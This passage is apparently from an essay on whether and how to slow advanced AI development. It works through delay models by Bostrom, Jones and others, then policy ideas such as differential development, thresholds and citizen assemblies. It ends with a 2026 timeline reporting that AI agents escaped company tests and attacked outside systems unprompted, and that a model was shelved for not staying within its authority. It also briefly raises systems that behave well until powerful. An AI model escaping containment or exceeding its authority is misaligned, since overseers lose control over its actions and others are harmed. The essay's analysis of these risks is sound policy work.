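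Preparation probably doesn't reduce risk at a constant rate either. In his 2026 paper on superintelligence, Bostrom expects researchers to learn most once they have a system capable enough to worry about, because they can then test that system directly. In one of his scenarios, the risk falls by 70% a year for the first three or four months, by 25% a year for another year, and much more slowly after that. If the risk is 20% when the system is ready, the best pause lasts 1.3 years. He sums up the policy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning rapid progress towards a capable system and then a pause before deploying it fully.

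This is a plausible account of engineering, but the rates are guesses. At these rates, the risk at launch would still be about 10%. The policy also requires developers to stop when they have a finished product and competitors close behind, and it gives little protection if a system can escape during testing.

### What if a less careful developer gets there first?

So far one careful developer has controlled the launch date. Now suppose a less careful rival may launch first, at a constant rate of λ a year, and that its launch would carry a risk k of catastrophe. The careful developer should then stop waiting when its own risk falls to

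q* = (b + λk)/(r + b + λ)

If λ is 5% a year and k is 40%, the best delay for humanity drops from 24 years to about 4. Waiting 24 years would give humanity a 71% chance, which is worse than the 80% from launching immediately. If λ is 10%, the best delay is about one year, and with b at 1% the best delay is zero.

This is the inevitabilist's best argument against delay by one developer or one country. But the same figures show how much an agreement could be worth, because most of the danger comes from having a careless competitor, and good timing does little to reduce it. With λ at 5%, the best delay gives humanity an 83% chance, only three percentage points more than an immediate launch. Removing the rival would add another 14 points.

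The result also depends on the rival staying careless. If the careful developer publishes its safety methods and the rival uses them, k falls and waiting becomes less dangerous. The developer also has to be right that it is the careful one, which every developer in a race has reason to believe about itself.

### Whose lives count?

The gap between 8 and 24 years comes from an old dispute in ethics. Total utilitarians count the welfare of everyone who might ever live. People who hold person-affecting views judge an action by how it affects particular people, and they think that failing to create a happy person harms nobody.

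Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, begins with an argument for enormous haste. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains about 10¹³ stars. If each could support ten billion people, every second of delay in settling them would lose more than ten trillion potential lives. But galaxies last for billions of years, and any delay people can realistically cause is tiny by comparison. If a future civilisation would last L years and an extra precaution raises its chance of existing by Δp, the precaution is worth a delay of roughly

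Δp · L

With L at a billion years and Δp at one percentage point, that is ten million years. Bostrom concludes that total utilitarians should try above all to reduce existential risk, even at a considerable cost in speed. (Later writers often use "astronomical waste" for what would be lost if humanity never expanded at all, according to an encyclopedia entry, *Astronomical waste*.)

The figure of ten million years holds only if waiting carries no risk. At a background risk of 0.1% a year, ten years of waiting would cancel the one-percentage-point reduction in risk. At 1 in 87,000 a year, the likely upper limit on natural risk inferred from the history of *Homo sapiens*, this would take about 870 years. Someone persuaded by the argument should therefore use the smaller b in the worked example, which gives a delay of decades.

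The 2003 paper already noted that a person-affecting utilitarian would care more about speed, because people now alive can benefit only if they live long enough. Bostrom's 2026 paper works this out in detail. In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left, and a successful superintelligence would extend that to 1,400 by keeping everyone's death rate at the level of a healthy 20-year-old. If launching it carries a risk x of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when

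(1 − x) · 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97%.

For the timing question, he uses a death rate m₀ before the launch, a lower rate m₁ afterwards and an initial risk p₀. If the launch happens at time t, expected remaining life is

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) · (1 − p₀e^(−rt))/m₁

The first term counts the years people live before the launch, and the other counts those they can expect afterwards. The best delay is

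t* = (1/r) · ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

If nobody dies after a successful launch, m₁ is zero and this becomes the formula in the worked example, with m₀ in place of b. With his death rates and the worked example's other figures, the best delay is only about two years. It is shorter than 8 years mainly because he sets m₀ at 2.5%, the constant death rate at which people live another 40 years on average.

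The 97% figure depends heavily on how many years superintelligence adds to people's lives and how much they care about the distant future. It drops to 33% if superintelligence adds only 20 years. At a discount rate of 3% a year, 1,400 expected years are worth about 33 years today and 40 expected years are worth about 18, so the highest acceptable risk is about 44%. Bostrom finds that the advice for a 50% risk that never improves changes from launching immediately to never launching. He also notes that better medicine from another source would justify a longer wait, but he doesn't estimate how likely that is.

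Commenters on an online copy of the paper mostly attacked its ethics. Jan Kulveit, an AI researcher, objected that the calculation leaves out things people want, such as happy lives for their children and a world that doesn't end. Another argued that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have gambled humanity's future on very slim chances of immortality. Bostrom replied that he does not think the person-affecting view is the whole truth and that he was working out the implications of one part of a more complicated ethics. He also argued that voters and governments give little weight to people who might exist thousands of years from now.

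He is probably right about governments, but few parents would agree that extinction is acceptable as long as everyone now alive has a long life first. The objection about earlier generations is also good, because if five successive generations each accepted a 20% risk of extinction for their own benefit, humanity would have only a 33% chance of surviving them all.

Kulveit also predicted that people would quote the paper in support of acceleration and ignore its qualifications. Clark (2026) introduced the paper in *Import AI 445* under a heading that said people should "go for it". Bostrom denies that the analysis by itself supports any particular policy.

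### Can faster growth make people safer?

In the worked example, the outcome depends on a single launch. Economists more often model technology as advancing every year, with the yearly risk depending on how advanced it is. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use a model of this kind and find that faster growth may raise the yearly risk at first but typically lowers the chance that a catastrophe ever happens.

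The first of their two reasons is that a faster society spends less time at each dangerous stage. Suppose a stage of technology carries a risk of 0.5% a year. If a society takes 100 years to pass through it, the cumulative risk is 39%. If progress is twice as fast, the stage lasts 50 years and the risk is 22%.

This reasoning works for background risk. But if the danger comes from introducing each invention, faster progress only squeezes the same transitions into fewer years, and if haste makes people careless, the total goes up. Suppose a century's worth of progress lies ahead, background risk is 0.4% a year, and each year's worth of progress carries an extra risk of 0.1% at the normal pace, rising in proportion to the pace. At v times the normal pace, the yearly risks add up to

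0.4/v + 0.1v

The total risk is lowest at twice the normal pace of progress, where the chance of catastrophe is 33%, compared with 39% at the normal pace. It is 57% at both half and eight times the normal pace. In the 2025 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the safest growth rate is typically above zero and may easily be high. A society growing more slowly than that rate could become both richer and safer by speeding up.

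The other reason is that richer people will pay more for safety. Someone who already has plenty gains little from extra consumption but has a lot to lose by dying. Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore expect an "existential risk Kuznets curve", in which the yearly risk first rises with technology and later falls. The name comes from the economist Simon Kuznets, who suggested that inequality rises and then falls as countries develop. In an earlier draft, Aschenbrenner called the dangerous middle period a "time of perils", when people are advanced enough to destroy themselves but not rich enough to spend much on preventing it.

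A simplified model shows what the argument needs. Let A be the level of technology and x the share of its potential output that society consumes, with the rest going to safety. Suppose the yearly risk is proportional to A^α · x^β. Technology then raises the risk at a rate set by α, and sacrificing consumption lowers it at a rate set by β. Let γ measure how quickly extra consumption loses its value, and treat the value of survival as constant. While A is low, society spends nothing on safety and the risk rises. Once it is worth spending something, the best policy makes the yearly risk proportional to

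A^(−(β − α)(γ − 1)/(β + γ − 1))

The risk falls as technology advances only if β is greater than α (sacrifice is more powerful than the technology it is meant to control) and γ is greater than 1 (extra consumption loses its value fairly quickly). With α = 1, β = 2 and γ = 2, an eightfold advance in technology halves the yearly risk. If the risk starts at 0.1% a year and technology improves by 3% a year, the chance of ever suffering a catastrophe is about 10%. If technology improves by 6% a year, the chance is about 5%. If growth stops, the risk stays at 0.1% a year and catastrophe is eventually certain.

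But to achieve this, society has to cut the share of potential output it consumes by three-quarters during that eightfold advance. For comparison, the United States spent about 40% of its output on defence at the height of the Second World War. The model also has a single planner who acts for everyone. If ten equal countries each counted only their own citizens' lives, they would spend less on safety, and the yearly risk would be about 4.6 times as high.

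The philosopher David Thorstad has a more basic objection, according to *Summary: High risk, low reward*. He considers the Kuznets curve the best argument for a time of perils, but says that consumption drives the risk in Aschenbrenner's early version, whereas the worst dangers plausibly come from technology. In the simplified model, technology raises the risk, so his objection becomes a doubt about whether β is greater than α. That may be true for engineered viruses, since vaccines, air filters and protective suits could help. Nobody knows whether any amount of spending would be enough to make a machine more intelligent than its makers safe. Aschenbrenner warned that an eventual catastrophe may be unavoidable if growth increases the danger strongly and safety research has rapidly diminishing returns.

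### How much risk is extra wealth worth?

AI might make people rich even if it makes nobody safer. Stanford economist Charles Jones tried to work out how much danger would be worth accepting for that wealth. His results surprised him, according to SIEPR, the Stanford policy institute where he is a senior fellow.

In the simpler model in *The AI Dilemma*, Jones (2024) supposes that AI raises consumption by 10% a year but brings a 1% risk of extinction in each year that people use it. They can use it for T years, then switch it off and keep their gains. The best T maximises

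e^(−δT) · u(c), where c = e^(gT)

Here g is the growth rate, δ is the yearly risk, c is consumption relative to today, and u is the utility people get from it. Setting the derivative to zero gives

u(c)/(c · u′(c)) = g/δ

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, and is about 6 for an American today. With these figures, people should keep using AI until that value reaches 10.

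How soon that happens depends on the utility function. If utility is logarithmic, so that every doubling of consumption is worth the same, people should use AI for 40 years, become 55 times as rich and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If extra wealth loses its value somewhat faster (γ = 2 instead of 1), they should stop after about four and a half years, with a 57% gain in consumption and a 4% chance of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, they should never start using AI in either case.

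This is uncomfortable because economists routinely use both utility functions but seldom have reason to test them at 55 times present incomes. When γ is 2, utility can rise only a sixth above its present level, so even infinite wealth would not justify a single risk greater than one in seven. Logarithmic utility has no upper limit, so it puts no such cap on the acceptable risk.

Better health can justify more risk than greater wealth can, because people would be risking lives to save lives. Suppose 1% of people die each year, people discount the future at 1% a year, and AI would halve the death rate. If each year of life is worth u, a person's remaining life is worth u/0.02 without AI and u/0.015 with it, so they would accept a one-off risk of death of up to 25% for the health gain alone. This figure doesn't depend on the shape of the utility function. Jones likewise finds that people should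 tolerate much more risk if AI reduces mortality.

Jones's simpler model leaves out safety research, so waiting can't reduce the danger, and it assumes that people can switch AI off at any time. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* by Houlden (2024) extends Jones's work to allow for safety progress during a pause. Houlden later reported an error in the code that calculated the best pauses. It had settled on a locally best answer and missed better ones. With the corrected code, a pause is worthwhile in some cases. This kind of error is easy to make when a small change in the assumptions can shift the best answer from no delay to a long one.

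Jones's 2025 paper *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* starts from the value American regulators place on a life saved, roughly $10 million. At that price, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the country's yearly output per head. The paper also notes that the United States gave up about 4% of its output in the pandemic to fight a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Its model generally favours spending at least 1% of national income a year on reducing the risk from AI, even without counting the interests of future generations. The argument is weakest on effectiveness, since a large budget achieves little if researchers don't know how to use it. The conclusion is still useful because it doesn't depend on choosing a launch date.

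### Waiting to learn

Another reason to go slowly is that people may find out whether a technology is dangerous before they depend on it. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman modelled this in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024). In their model, a new technology makes each industry that adopts it more productive but may cause serious damage. Society gradually learns about the danger, and some industries that have adopted the technology can't go back. Acemoglu and Lensman find that adoption should be slow at first and then speed up as people grow more confident that the technology is safe.

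They also find that if the damage is proportional to the technology's productivity, faster improvement is a reason to adopt it more slowly. Adopting a year early brings only one year of today's benefits, but an industry that can't stop using the technology may suffer growing damage forever. Suppose a year of early use is worth 1 and carries a 3% chance of permanent damage, which also starts at 1 a year. With a 5% discount rate, damage that grows by 1% a year has a present value of 1/(0.05 − 0.01), or 25, so the expected loss is 0.75 and adopting early is worthwhile. If the damage grows by 3% a year, its present value is 50 and the expected loss is 1.5, so waiting is better.

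Their case for waiting depends on people learning as time passes, even if few use the technology. If people learn mainly from use, as Gans assumes, slow adoption also means slow learning. Each view may be right about different dangers. Before a model is released, researchers can study whether it would help someone make a virus, but some other dangers appear only in widespread use.

### Does the danger end with the transition?

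In the worked example, all danger ends when the technology arrives, which is a strong assumption for any technology. If a yearly risk of c remains afterwards, the reduction in yearly risk, b − c, replaces b in the formula. If superintelligence halved a 0.1% yearly extinction risk, the best delay would rise from 24 years to about 29. If it didn't lower the yearly risk at all, humanity would have no safety reason to introduce it.

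Techno-optimists therefore need c to be small. The proactionary principle also counts the wealth and health forgone through delay. Jones's results show that these benefits can justify anything from almost no risk to a one-in-three chance of extinction. An inevitabilist believes λ is high and nobody can lower it. Advocates of precaution usually expect preparation to work and doubt that background risk is high. But the strictest of them, who follow maximin or treat any chance of ruin as infinitely bad, would reject the calculation.

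Techno-progressive managers can object that the models take r and λ as fixed when governments could change them. Public money might speed up safety research, and inspections might restrain careless rivals. Suppose preparation halved the risk every two and a half years instead of every five. The best delay for humanity would fall from 24 years to about 14, and its chance of survival would rise from 97% to 98%. For people now alive, the best delay would fall from 8 years to about 6, and their chance would rise from 86% to 91%. Faster preparation would benefit both groups and bring their preferred dates closer.

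## Can development be steered without being stopped?

Governments would need the right institutions to speed up safety research and restrain careless developers. Techno-progressives have tried to work out what those institutions would look like.

### Relinquish or regulate

James Hughes developed his version of this view in reply to Bill Joy, then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) warned that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology might make humans an endangered species. He singled these out because their products, unlike bombs, might copy themselves, and one engineered virus can become billions. He wanted people to relinquish the most dangerous technologies by limiting "our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". Stanford University's *Suggested Solutions* quotes his argument that "truth cannot be the highest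 goal" if open access to knowledge puts everyone in danger of extinction.

Critics soon called relinquishment unrealistic. *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), published on the website of Max More's Extropy Institute, was one such response. Hughes agrees with Joy about the danger but thinks relinquishment is unrealistic because governments will never give up technologies that could also cure diseases and supply energy. A complete ban would also stop research on defences, leaving countries that obeyed it helpless against those that cheated, as the Soviet Union did with biological weapons. People would still face natural epidemics too.

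Hughes wants international agencies to inspect laboratories, backed by economic sanctions and ultimately military force. He supports a proposal by the biologist George Church to control machines that make DNA. Each machine would carry an electronic locator and be designed not to make dangerous pathogens, and manufacturers would sell them only to approved laboratories.

His nearest model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civil nuclear plants, and he admits that its record is weak. Neither the United States nor Russia would let inspectors into its own nuclear facilities at any time. Talks on inspections for biological weapons collapsed in 2001. (Hughes writes that the United States withdrew from the Biological Weapons Convention that year. In fact it rejected the proposed inspection rules and stayed in the treaty.)

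This record weakens Hughes's case against Joy. Hughes dismisses relinquishment because governments won't agree to it, then concedes that calls for powerful international agencies may sound just as unrealistic. A ban can also be easier to police than regulation, since an inspector who finds a forbidden organism doesn't have to work out what it is for. But governments give up less under regulation, and a country that can keep its medicines and profits has less reason to cheat.

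Hughes was too pessimistic about inspecting AI. In 2007 he thought the idea of an AI "facility" was irrelevant, so monitoring would have to cover the world's computer networks. But for now, the largest systems need data centres that are hard to hide.

### Sharing the benefits

Hughes first called his position "democratic transhumanism". By 2009, when he gave an interview published by IEET, he and his allies preferred "technoprogressive". He wanted public money for research, independent agencies to test the resulting technologies, and universal healthcare to give everyone access to them. In Paris in 2014, a group of transhumanists issued a Technoprogressive Declaration that called for both technological progress and democracy.

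IEET's *The Technoprogressive Agenda After Fascism*, which Hughes wrote about ten years later, applies these ideas to AI. He considers the European Union's regulations a good start, but wants governments to experiment with owning the most powerful models or running them as public utilities. He also says progressives have regulated too much and built too little, and blames regulation for the failure of California's high-speed rail plans.

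Fair access to a technology can make a treaty easier to negotiate, though it doesn't make the technology less dangerous. In the talks on biological weapons, developing countries insisted on help in acquiring biotechnology for peaceful purposes. The Non-Proliferation Treaty similarly offers its members access to civil nuclear technology in return for giving up the bomb. Such bargains also spread dangerous abilities. India made the plutonium for its first nuclear test, in 1974, in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use.

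### Putting the protection first

Bostrom's differential technological development is a way to reduce danger without stopping progress in general. In the 2022 paper *Differential Technology Development*, Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues distinguish three classes of technology that reduce the risks from other technologies. *Safety technologies* make a risky technology less dangerous, as an electronic lock does for a nuclear weapon. *Defensive technologies* protect people from its effects, as a vaccine does. *Substitute technologies* provide similar benefits with less danger, as solar panels do when they replace coal. Sandbrink and colleagues want governments and funders to consider how technologies affect one another, instead of assessing each one alone.

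For example, one defence against engineered viruses would be a worldwide network that reads the genetic material in sewage and flags any unfamiliar sequence that keeps becoming more common. It could reveal a new virus before doctors noticed anything unusual. If infections double every five days, discovering the virus at 1,000 infections instead of 100,000 gives people an extra 33 days to hand out masks and start on a vaccine.

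Suppose that software able to help a small group design a pandemic virus will arrive in 6 years, and a detection network in 12. Once the software exists, the chance of a catastrophic attack is 1% a year without the network and 0.2% a year with it. The order matters because, with these invented figures, the annual risk is five times as high during the six years between the software's arrival and the network's.

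| Policy | Software arrives | Network arrives | Chance of catastrophe within 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present course | Year 6 | Year 12 | 7.3% |
| Slow both by two years | Year 8 | Year 14 | 7.0% |
| Delay only the software by two years | Year 8 | Year 12 | 5.5% |
| Build the network four years sooner | Year 6 | Year 8 | 4.3% |
| Delay the software and speed up the network | Year 8 | Year 8 | 2.4% |

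Slowing both technologies equally hardly helps, because people would still have the dangerous software for six years without the network. The other policies shorten that gap. All of this assumes that governments respond to the alarm. A network that detects a virus in a country with no masks, tests or vaccine factories would reduce the risk much less.

Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, doubt that anyone can tell which technologies will be most dangerous years before they exist. They also ask why it should be easier to speed up and slow down many connected technologies than to ban the worst. They have a point about slowing technologies down, because delaying the software by two years would take much the same international agreement as a two-year ban. Speeding up detection is different, because one government or charity can pay for it without anyone else's consent. It also needs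 less foresight, since the network would be useful against natural epidemics even if nobody ever engineered a virus.

Many technologies don't fit neatly into one class. Software that designs viruses might also design vaccines, so some people would die if it were delayed. Hughes describes Australian researchers who were trying to make a contraceptive for mice and accidentally created a mousepox virus that killed every mouse it infected. In 2005 Joy and Kurzweil, who usually disagreed, jointly condemned the online publication of the 1918 influenza virus's genome as a recipe for bioterrorism. The scientists who reconstructed the virus wanted to know what had made it so deadly, knowledge that might help doctors prepare for the next pandemic.

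### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency Ethereum, turned the idea into a programme in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. He called it d/acc, short for defensive acceleration, and said the "d" could also stand for decentralisation, democracy or differential. He wants faster development of technologies that protect people from disease, cyberattacks and misinformation, and that maintain food and energy supplies in a crisis.

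Part of his argument is political. He argues that people need someone strong to protect them where attack is easy, but can stay safe without submitting to a powerful ruler where defence is easy, as in the mountains of Switzerland. Better air filters and more secure software would therefore weaken the case for a police state as well as make disasters less likely.

But a defence can help an attacker. A nuclear power with a reliable missile shield could strike first without fearing retaliation. Partly for this reason, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit their missile defences.

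Buterin revised the programme in January 2025, partly because powerful AI might arrive before the defences were ready. He proposed making the people who use, deploy and develop AI liable for the damage it does. If that proved insufficient, he would support the means for a "soft pause", despite his wariness of central power. The pause would cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two. Large AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies signed a permit every week, and each permit would cover every chip, so nobody could exempt a favoured company.

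### Thresholds and the Collingridge dilemma

Regulators can also let a technology advance until it reaches a threshold set in advance, at which point stricter safeguards become compulsory. American stock exchanges work this way. They stop trading for 15 minutes if a leading share index falls 7% in a day and close early if it falls 20%, so nobody has to argue about the burden of proof during a crash.

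The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if it took more than 10²⁵ operations to train. The model's developer must then assess the dangers and report serious incidents. Several AI companies have set their own thresholds, based on what a system can do.

The hard part is choosing what to measure. Computation is easy to count but is only a rough measure of how dangerous a system is. If better methods halve the computation needed for a given ability every year, then after three years a developer could match a model at the European threshold with 1.25 × 10²⁴ operations, and the presumption would not apply to the new model. Tests of ability are more relevant, but a developer can run them badly. *Social Control of Technological Risks* points out that new technology can also blur the concepts a law depends on. For example, a law that lists dangerous viruses by name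 may not cover one designed by a computer.

Thresholds partly answer the dilemma David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is still easy to change, nobody knows what harm it will do, and by the time people know, companies and customers depend on it. Leaded petrol went on sale in 1923, and the last country to sell it for cars stopped in 2021. Its dangers were partly known early on, since doctors warned about lead in the 1920s, but the industry prevailed.

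With a threshold, regulators can settle the rule while they still have influence and apply it once they know more. However, a company about to cross the threshold will have a strong reason to get it moved. Collingridge preferred to limit the harm from mistakes by developing technologies in small steps, keeping designs flexible and leaving decisions to many separate groups. His advice has the same limits as the proactionary case for small, reversible steps.

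### When regulators depend on the companies they regulate

A regulator can come to serve the industry it oversees. Before two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, the American aviation regulator had left much of the safety certification to Boeing employees, who understood the aircraft better than the government's staff did. Regulators often delegate work for this reason, and it would apply even more strongly to AI. Hughes sees a similar problem in the Codex Alimentarius, an international body that sets food standards. Campaigners complain that it consults company representatives far more often than public health advocates.

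Hughes proposes openness and popular pressure as remedies. Trade unions, journalists and campaign groups can investigate a company and embarrass a timid regulator, but only in countries that allow it. He considers secret military programmes the greatest danger, and these groups can do very little about them.

Public ownership might not help either. The US Atomic Energy Commission promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress split the agency in 1974, after critics complained that it couldn't do both properly. A government that owned the leading AI model would have a similar conflict of interest, especially if it wanted the model for its army.

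### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that governments can steer AI without drastic measures. They compare AI to electricity, which took decades to transform the world because factories had to reorganise before they could use it well. They expect people to remain in control of AI, and they reject the idea that the technology determines its own future.

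They also reject "nonproliferation", attempts to restrict powerful AI to a few developers through licences, export controls or bans on publishing models. They think such rules would be hard to enforce because the knowledge is already widespread and the cost keeps falling. Concentration also creates a single point of failure. In the 2000s, computer worms spread widely because so many machines ran the same software, Microsoft Windows.

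Their alternative is resilience, the ability to absorb a shock and keep functioning. They divide the policies into four groups:

- *Protecting society in general*, including the free press and fair labour markets.
- *Building the capacity to respond*, through research, transparency rules and more technical expertise in government.
- *Preparing for particular harms*, with early warning systems, better defences, compulsory incident reports and protection for whistleblowers.
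- *Spreading AI widely*, through competition, published models and several independent regulators.

Narayanan and Kapoor think the first three groups would help whatever AI turns out to be. They acknowledge that the fourth would make a superintelligence harder to control, but recommend pursuing it cautiously and changing course if necessary. Changing course may be impossible once developers have published their models. A government unsure which future to expect could adopt the policies in the first three groups now and be much slower to encourage the publication of the most powerful models.

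According to Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, their objection is only to overly aggressive safety laws, such as the Californian bill that the state's governor vetoed in 2024. They do support regulation, and think it can help a technology to spread. Their example is small drones, which became much more common in the United States after the aviation regulator set clear rules in 2016. (Drones were also getting cheaper and better, so the rules probably don't deserve all the credit.)

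People who disagree with Narayanan and Kapoor about AI may still accept some of their policies. *AI is Not Normal Technology* rejects the idea that AI is merely a new tool, but considers it all the more important to keep developing defences as attackers improve. The main disagreement is about failures too large to absorb. Narayanan and Kapoor regard a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals as speculative, and expect a badly behaved system to fail in minor tasks before anyone trusts it with major ones. But if a system behaved well until it had enough power to do otherwise, resilience would come too late.

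### Inventions that ordinary regulation could not contain

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is a bleak challenge to the idea that development can be steered. In a 2019 paper, he compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. The hypothesis is that if technological development continues, people will eventually gain abilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless they greatly strengthen policing and global government.

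One sort of black ball would let individuals cause mass destruction. Bostrom imagines that nuclear weapons had turned out to be easy to make from common materials. Let N be the number of people able to make a weapon, f the fraction who try to use one in a given year, and s the share of attempts that the police stop. The expected number of successful attacks a year is

N · f · (1 − s)

If a million people can carry out an attack and one in a million tries each year, the police can keep successful attacks to one a century by stopping 99% of attempts. If a billion people can, there will be about 1,000 attempts a year, and the police would have to stop 99.999% of them for the same result, which no ordinary police force comes close to doing.

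Bostrom therefore considers ubiquitous surveillance. He imagines that everyone would have to wear a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, which would alert officials to suspicious behaviour. If the black ball were instead a weapon that allowed one state to destroy another without fear of retaliation, governments would need strong international controls more than surveillance of their citizens.

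AIER, an American free-market institute, published a critique that links his proposal to "turnkey totalitarianism", in which one government builds the machinery of a police state and a later one only has to switch it on. Cremer and Kemp add that the militaries, large technology firms and powerful states most likely to create the danger would probably run the surveillance. They also find little evidence that mass surveillance has prevented terrorist attacks in the United States.

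Bostrom's defenders can say that he is exploring what would follow if the hypothesis were true, not claiming that it is. Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, an earlier version of their paper, find this unconvincing, since he published in a policy journal, listed the policy implications and promoted the idea in a talk with over 2.5 million views. Still, his argument doesn't depend on his motives. If a black ball exists, people who dislike surveillance need another way to lower N, f or the damage from each attack. Controls on materials and equipment might keep N small, as they have for nuclear weapons, and Buterin's defences might limit the damage. Both would work best if they were in place before the invention, when nobody could be sure it was coming.

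### Who should decide?

Techno-progressives want democratic institutions to choose which risks to take. Cremer and Kemp think the study of existential risk has been moving in the opposite direction. In their view, the field's dominant "techno-utopian approach" combines transhumanism, total utilitarianism and the belief that effects on the far future can outweigh the needs of people alive today. They think few people hold all these views. In one survey, only 23.6% of philosophers accepted consequentialism, the broader family of theories to which utilitarianism belongs. Researchers in the field are also concentrated in a few wealthy places and get much of their money from billionaires.

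They argue that this outlook affects the advice, because someone who defines a permanent halt in technology as an existential catastrophe will be reluctant to recommend halting anything. In the 2021 version they point out that people in the field often favour stopping risky research on viruses but rarely favour stopping AI, and suspect that this is because AI is central to the future those people want.

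There are other possible explanations. Experiments that make viruses more dangerous have few uses and take place in few laboratories, so little would be lost by banning them. People can also fear extinction without sharing the whole outlook. Cremer and Kemp accept that many moral theories condemn extinction, and that an unpopular idea can still be right. Hughes is a transhumanist who wants far more democratic control, so transhumanism is compatible with wanting that control.

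Their criticism of how decisions are made is more persuasive than their criticism of motives. Experts cannot deduce from evidence how much extinction risk is worth accepting for longer lives, and the people who would bear the risk have a claim to be consulted. Cremer and Kemp propose assemblies of ordinary citizens who would study a question before voting on it. They cite research suggesting that diverse groups can solve problems better than groups of similar experts, and they point to climate assemblies that recommended ambitious policies.

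It is less clear whether such assemblies would judge unfamiliar technologies well. Voters have sometimes rejected nuclear power in favour of fuels that kill far more people. An assembly in one country also can't speak for the rest of the world, and future generations can't take part. Cremer and Kemp propose separating the study of risks from the ethics of extinction. This suggests a sensible division of labour, in which experts estimate the dangers and publish their assumptions, and the public decides which risks are acceptable.

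### Has deliberate steering worked?

Governments have deliberately changed the direction of technology. In 1970 the US Congress required carmakers to cut the main pollutants from new cars by about 90% within roughly five years, although nobody knew how to do it at a reasonable price. The makers protested and won several extensions, but from 1975 they fitted most new cars with catalytic converters. By the early 1980s they had met the main targets, and people kept their cars while breathing cleaner air. Other substitute technologies, such as solar power and the replacements for ozone-destroying chemicals, have had similar success.

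Defensive technology is harder to develop because it often has no customers until a disaster happens. After the anthrax attacks of 2001, the American government created a fund called BioShield to buy vaccines and treatments against biological weapons. Hughes reports that drug companies stayed away because they expected to sell only to government stockpiles. Congress then set up an agency, BARDA, that could pay companies in stages as they made progress. In 2020 BARDA helped finance several COVID-19 vaccines. Hughes proposes funding such work with a tax on the companies that profit from dangerous technologies.

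Cremer and Kemp give the example of weather modification. During the Vietnam War, the United States tried to prolong the monsoon to disrupt enemy supply lines. A treaty opened for signature in 1977 banned hostile uses of such techniques, and they think the treaty curtailed further research. But the techniques had never worked very well, and the treaty allowed peaceful uses, so armies gave up little.

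The recombinant DNA rules of the 1970s are the clearest case of scientists deliberately developing a safeguard before doing the risky work. Some experiments had to wait until specially weakened bacteria were available. The microbiologist Roy Curtiss and his colleagues spent more than a year breeding a suitable strain, and the National Institutes of Health approved it in 1976. Researchers waited because they needed government grants, faced a fairly short delay and had no military rival about to overtake them.

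## What does each stance advise about slowing the development of advanced AI?

The companies that build the most capable AI systems have private money and close rivals, unlike the biologists who waited for weakened bacteria in the 1970s, who needed government grants and had no rival about to overtake them. Even so, by the end of 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, the two leading companies, had both called for limits on the advance of AI. People on each side of the argument over slowing AI have drawn on all five stances, often several at once.

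### From the pause letter to December 2026

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with existential risk, published an open letter. Its signatories, who included Elon Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. No major laboratory did so. In October 2025 the institute published a statement whose signatories called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it.

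In February 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

During the summer of 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped from company tests and attacked outside computer systems without being asked to. On 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including senior executives, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They wanted the US government to support international work on the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but didn't ask for an immediate slowdown (MLex, 2026, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*).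 OpenAI endorsed the idea as a company, though only for "some point in the future", in a reply quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further on 12 September, proposing three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026): independent evaluators working inside every leading AI company, agreement among companies in democratic countries on safety standards and limits, and coordination with authoritarian governments. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Altman also promised to let evaluators into OpenAI. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, and mentioned that his company had delayed a model over safety concerns. President Donald Trump called fear of AI a "hoax",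 according to *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* in The New Indian Express.

OpenAI had already paused some training after the summer's incidents. In September it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models while it worked on safety and security, at what it called a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for release in October that had not reliably stayed within its authority in internal tests. By late November it had released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

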